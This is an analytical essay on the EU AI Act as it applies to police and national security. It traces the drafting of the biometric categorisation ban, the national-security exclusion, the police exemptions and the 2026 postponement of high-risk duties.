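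The case for police use is strongest where an officer can quickly check the result. Software that spots aggression in a football crowd might bring officers to a fight sooner, and if it is wrong, they will see that nothing is happening. Governments could also argue that the high-risk duties, once they apply, should expose tools that do not work.

A border officer cannot check a lie detector in this way, because the officer uses it when the truth is unknown. EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), dated 8 December, attacked governments for trying to preserve such tools in policing and migration. The campaigners have the better case on lie detectors. Police lose nothing from a ban on a tool that does not work, and legislators can change the law if someone builds one that does.

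### Sorting people by sensitive traits

Biometric categorisation means assigning people to groups by physical or behavioural traits such as face, voice or gait. It does not require identifying them. The Act excludes minor features of a commercial service that are technically necessary to it, such as a filter that shows shoppers how glasses would look on them.

Parliament wanted to ban biometric categorisation by any "sensitive or protected" trait. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) gives gender, race, ethnicity, citizenship status, religion and political orientation as examples. The Council's drafts listed fewer traits and let police use any of those that had a link to a crime.

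| Text | Traits in the ban | Exception relevant to police |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | All sensitive or protected traits | None |
| October note | Political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation | Direct link with a specific crime or threat |
| November note | Adds trade union membership, philosophical beliefs and sex life | Any link with a specific crime or threat |
| December paper | Adds race | Direct link, and the data must be necessary to establish it |
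| Final Act | Same as December | No crime-link exception, but a clause on labelling, filtering and categorising data |

Race was missing from both the October and November lists, although the October note named it among the traits that EU law protects. Under the November draft, police could have sorted faces by race without a link to a crime, subject to the high-risk duties and data protection law. The December paper added race but kept the exception for categorisation linked to a crime, giving religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples. The final Act dropped the exception. Gender, age, ethnicity and citizenship status are not on the Act's list, and under the guidelines, categorisation by protected traits that the ban does not cover is high-risk.

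In a note to the Council dated 24 November 2023, which Maggiore and colleagues quote, France called it "very important to preserve the possibility" of searching for someone who expresses a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge or accessory. This would apply only if the person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

The guidelines later gave France much of this by excluding clothes and accessories, such as scarves and crosses, from biometric categorisation, because these are not biometric data. Police may therefore search footage for a badge without breaking the ban in Article 5(1)(g), even if the search has no link to terrorism. If they then compare the wearer's face with a database, the rules on biometric identification apply. By contrast, the guidelines treat software that claims to deduce religion from a tattoo as illegal.

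Maggiore and colleagues make a much larger claim about the final Act, writing that the ban has an exception and that "police will be free to use the systems". The claim rests on the end of Article 5(1)(g), under which the ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read alone, those last words could exempt all biometric categorisation by police.

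There are good reasons to read the clause more narrowly. It refers to categorising data, while the ban concerns categorising people to infer their race or beliefs. Recital 30 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 30 AI systems for biometric categorisation*) gives sorting images by hair or eye colour as its example of what police may do. The guidelines describe police filtering suspected child abuse images by age, gender, scars or eye colour to identify victims. The drafting history also supports the narrower reading. The Council had asked for an exception limited to traits with a direct link to a crime, and Parliament refused it, so it would be odd if the final text gave police an unlimited one.

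The claim is therefore wrong on the most plausible reading, but the wording is loose enough for a police force to test it. A court would have to settle the matter, since the guidelines are not binding. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

If police have footage of a crowd after a religiously motivated attack, and a witness saw a red-haired man with a scar, they are allowed to use software to pick out the matching faces. They are not allowed to use it to pick out faces that look Muslim, although the December paper might have allowed this if religion had a direct link to the attack. Skin colour is a less clear case. Under the guidelines, sorting people by skin colour is different from deducing their race and is not banned, but the results could be much the same in practice. The main protection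 would be the EU's data protection law for police, which forbids profiling that leads to racial discrimination.

The Council argued for an exception because some crimes are political or religious, so a suspect's beliefs can be relevant evidence. They can be, but that does not mean police need to infer them from a face. France's example was a badge, which a person chooses to wear and an officer can see. Beliefs have no reliable bodily sign, so the software would mostly pick out people who resemble a stereotype. Race may be easier to guess from appearance, but accuracy would not remove the objection that police would be treating people as possible suspects because of how they look.

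## The national-security exclusion and the exemptions for police

The AI Act gave governments two kinds of relief. It excludes national security entirely, so none of its bans, duties or supervision apply there. It still binds the police but exempts them from particular duties, such as making a public entry in a register. The national-security exclusion was the more bitterly disputed.

### From military systems to national security

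The exclusion is in Article 2(3). The Commission's version covered only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and Parliament did not change it. France wanted a much broader exclusion. On 18 November 2022, as the ambassadors settled the Council's position, the French representative told Coreper that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to the minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

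The word "maintained" suggests that the exclusion was already in the Council's draft and that France was defending it. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, a report on the November meeting, attributed the exclusion to "a number of Member States".

The table follows the clause through the Council of the EU's October and November notes, the December paper from Henning and the final law.

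| Text | The Act does not apply to | Separate wording on national security | Limited to "exclusively" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Military systems | None | Yes |
| Council, December 2022 | Military, defence and national-security activities | None needed | No |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Military systems | None | Yes |
| October note, first option | No outright exclusion | Act is "without prejudice" to national powers over defence and national security, "in line with EU law" | No |
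| October note, second option | Military and defence, as in the Council's text | Something more flexible, perhaps from the Data Act | No |
| November note | Military and defence activities | Act does not affect national powers over public or national security | No |
| December paper | Military and defence systems | Act is without prejudice to national powers over national security | Yes |
| Final Act | Military, defence and national-security systems | Act does not affect national powers over national security | Yes |

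By November, Spain had concluded that Parliament "appears to have no flexibility" to accept the Council's wording, so it split the clause in two. Military and defence work stayed outside the Act, while the national-security part would only provide that the Act did not affect member states' powers. This is weaker protection, because a government can have the power to run an intelligence service and still have to obey EU law when running it.

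But Spain also added "public security", which can include ordinary police work such as crowd control. If that phrase had stayed in the text, governments could have argued that the Act left most policing to them. The December paper no longer included the phrase.

### A late addition

The December paper's second paragraph, on what the Act does not apply to, mentions only "military or defence purposes". The Council of the EU's press release on the deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), uses the same description, as does *Parliament and Council Reach Provisional Agreement on World's First AI Rules* in the law journal eucrim. In the text that the ambassadors received on 26 January 2024, attached to the Council's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the second paragraph covers "military, defence or national security purposes".

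The drafters therefore probably added national security between 9 December and 26 January. The negotiators may instead have agreed on it during the last hours of the trilogue, and the Council may have left it out of a short press release, but no published document shows this.

Belgium, which had taken over the presidency by then, told the ambassadors that the wording had been "fine tuned" to bring it closer to the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, two other recent EU laws. The phrase understated the change, which turned a promise about national powers into a full exclusion. The January work was meant to bring the recitals into line with the articles, but on national security the recital stayed as the Council wanted it and the article moved closer to the recital.

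An unnamed source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the fight over the national-security exclusion was one of the toughest "and we lost it". Parliament did mostly lose on the wording of the clause, though it got back the word "exclusively", which the Council had deleted in 2022.

### What "exclusively" and "regardless of the type of entity" mean

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* confirms that this includes private companies, so a contractor that matches faces for an intelligence service is outside the Act to the same extent as the service. The Act also excludes systems that have not been sold or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A French agency could therefore buy an analysis from a foreign company without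 bringing that company's software under the Act.

The word "exclusively" matters when a system has several uses. Under recital 24, a company that sells software for both intelligence work and policing must meet the Act's requirements. If an intelligence service lends its software to detectives for a burglary case, the Act applies to that use too. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans take the same approach to mixed uses.

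Under the recital, however, if the police buy a system for ordinary law enforcement and then use it for national security, the Act does not cover the national-security use. The article itself supports this reading, because it excludes systems "if and insofar" as they are used for an excluded purpose. "Exclusively" therefore seems to describe the purpose of a particular use rather than every use of the equipment, so it limits the exclusion less than it first appears to.

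Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that suppliers with both national-security and other customers will have to develop two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. She doubts that the second version would be profitable, and suggests that the exclusion may be more of a "power play" than something governments use. However, the cost of a second version is not much of a safeguard, because a supplier could sell the compliant version to everyone and customers could still rely on the exclusion when using it for national security.

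### Does the exclusion conflict with EU law?

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state, so governments could present the exclusion as a restatement of the Treaty. But the EU Court of Justice has never accepted that a government can escape EU law just by invoking national security.

The main case, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), concerned laws that required telecoms companies to keep their customers' data. According to Vogiatzoglou, the Court held that only activities the state carries out itself fall outside EU law. If a government imposes duties on companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies, even if the purpose is national security. Maggiore and colleagues cite a 2022 ruling that reached the same conclusion. The 2020 dispute was about what governments had ordered companies to do, although Maggiore and colleagues describe the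 judgments as findings that French telecoms companies had broken EU law.

Vogiatzoglou argues that the words "regardless of the type of entity" do not reflect the Court's distinction between governments and companies. In her view, the case law is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act, so the Court could narrow the exclusion. Governments had already tried almost the same wording in 2021, in a proposed regulation on privacy in electronic communications.

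This argument probably goes too far. In the data-retention cases, the Court was deciding what existing privacy laws covered, and it did not require every later EU law to cover security contractors. Parliament and the Council could have chosen not to regulate AI at all, so they could presumably regulate it and leave some contractors out. The critics have a stronger point when they say that the Court reads security exceptions narrowly and expects a government to justify relying on one.

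Leaving an activity out of the Act does not make it legal under every other law, though a lawyer for the European People's Party told Maggiore and colleagues that Article 2(3) "goes against every Constitution". Ekker's point about national constitutions applies here too, although he was discussing the Act's exceptions generally. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. EU data protection law has one, but the Court's rulings limit it, and the law still applies if, for example, an internet provider or the police first collected the data.

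But these laws would not fully replace the AI Act. They generally require a court to assess whether a particular intrusion was necessary and proportionate, while Article 5 bans some practices outright and requires approval for each live search.

### One set of cameras, a robbery and a protest

Maggiore and colleagues write that police could now "freely" target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance if they have national-security concerns. Suppose a city's police have cameras with live face-matching software, which they use with a judge's approval to look for armed robbers. A climate group announces a march on the national parliament. The interior minister calls it a threat to national security, and the police compare every marcher's face with a database of activists.

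The Commission's draft would have covered this search, because the police are not the military. Under Spain's November draft, the minister could have claimed that the march was a matter of public security and that the Act did not affect the government's powers over it. The minister cannot make that argument under the final Act, so whether the Act covers the search depends on whether the march really threatens national security.

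Because of how recital 24 treats mixed uses, police use of the same cameras to find robbers does not settle the question. The Court's definition of national security is more useful. It covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. The Court distinguishes these from the general risk of disturbances to public security, "even of a serious nature". A march that blocks traffic, or one where some people may throw stones, clearly concerns public security. The minister's label would therefore be wrong, the Act would apply, and the live search would be illegal because it fits none of the exceptions.

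If the police had good evidence that an armed group planned to attack parliament during the march, the minister would have a much stronger claim to the exclusion. But the Act already allows live searches to prevent a terrorist attack, so the government would mainly use the exclusion to avoid approval, registration and reporting. If the police later used the matches to prosecute marchers for vandalism, that use would be ordinary law enforcement, and the Act would apply to it.

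So "freely" misstates the law. But in practice the government makes the first decision about what counts as national security, and it does not have to tell the Act's supervisors when it relies on the exclusion. The marchers may never find out that anyone scanned their faces. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight usually "only kicks in after the violation has taken place". This is a better criticism of the exclusion than the claim that it legalises surveillance of protests.

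### Duties that the police are spared

The Act applies to police work that is not national security, but with exemptions. In October Spain proposed accepting almost all of the exemptions the Council had asked for, and looked for compromises on only two, those covering the public register and the EU's large databases. EuroMed Rights complained on the last day of the trilogue that governments wanted to free police and migration authorities from transparency and accountability rules. The final exemptions do not go that far, but Parliament won less on them than on the bans.

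The Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems that the public can search. The Council wanted to leave police and border authorities out of it. Spain's October note offered two alternatives, a short public entry or an entry in a part of the database closed to the public. Its example for the public option was a Washington state law that requires police to publish accountability reports. In November Spain chose the closed option, with limited information, and the final Act does the same. Parliament made sure that supervisors can find out which systems a force uses, but journalists and defence lawyers cannot look them up.

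A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses it. A market surveillance authority can allow earlier use for reasons such as public security, and in an emergency the police can start first and ask that authority afterwards. Parliament wanted a judge to approve any use without the assessment. In the November note, Spain told the ambassadors that the Council would not accept this. It suggested restoring the Commission's power to review the authorities' decisions, a power the governments had deleted in 2022, and Parliament accepted this compromise. The Commission's review may stop a country from abusing the procedure, but it will usually come too late to prevent the first use.

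**Two-person checks.** When a remote identification system produces a match, at least two trained people must confirm it separately before anyone acts on it. The Act waives this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate, which lets each country decide when to do without it. Parliament got no visible concession here. One practical reason for the waiver is that a night patrol may not have a second trained officer available. But a second opinion is also most valuable in police work, because a false match can lead to an arrest.

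Police must report serious incidents and risks to the provider and the authorities, but they do not have to hand over sensitive operational data, such as details that could damage an investigation. Providers cannot demand these data when they monitor how their systems perform. This protects witnesses and undercover work, but it can also hide mistakes. If software picks out the wrong man, the images that would explain the error may be in the case file, where the provider cannot see them. Police are also exempt from the duty to tell people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is being used on them.

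In return for the exemptions, the Council had to agree that data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same conditions, would supervise high-risk police systems. According to the Council of the EU, these supervisors should be able to see all the personal data a system processes. This was probably Parliament's most useful gain in this part of the Act, because it lets someone outside the police examine information that is closed to the public.

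The EU runs several large databases for borders and policing, including the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people. The Commission proposed leaving older AI components of these databases outside the Act until a change in the underlying laws significantly altered them, which might never happen. Parliament wanted all these components to comply within four years of the Act's entry into force, which would have meant August 2028. The final Act set a deadline of the end of 2030, more than two years later than Parliament had asked for.

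### The delay to December 2027

Most of these exemptions have little effect so far, because the high-risk duties they exempt police from will not start until 2 December 2027. The institutions agreed on that delay on 7 May 2026, after brief negotiations. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the ambassadors agreed on the Council's mandate on 13 March, Parliament confirmed its own on 25 March, and the first trilogue took place the next day.

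Parliament and the Council adopted the change as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline of 2 August. The legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which affect high-risk systems generally, not only those used by police.

The amendment leaves the national-security exclusion and the police exemptions unchanged. It adds two bans to Article 5, on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026. The second ban has an exception for the police, who may generate such material to investigate crime if national law allows it. The amendment also requires equality bodies and other rights authorities to request a system's documents through the market surveillance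 authority, but they keep any power other laws give them to ask directly.

The delay matters most for uses such as police emotion recognition and searches of recorded footage. Parliament gave up its proposed bans on these in December 2023 in exchange for duties on high-risk systems that will start four years later. The conditions on live facial recognition already apply because they are in Article 5, but the detailed rules for the rights assessment they require have been postponed.

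Many systems will have even longer to comply. If a public authority's system is on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the authority and the provider have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before then. Under the original timetable, only systems in place by August 2026 would have had this extra time, so the postponement gives police another 16 months to buy systems that qualify. According to a recital, the extra time covers every unit of the same type and model, so a force could also buy a unit in 2028 if its design was on the market before the cutoff, and still have until August 2030 to comply.

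On a literal reading, the extra time covers the duties of users as well as providers, including the duty to get approval for searches of recorded footage. A police force that already has the software may therefore not need that approval under the Act until August 2030. A border agency that buys a lie detector in November 2027 could use it to question asylum seekers for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply.
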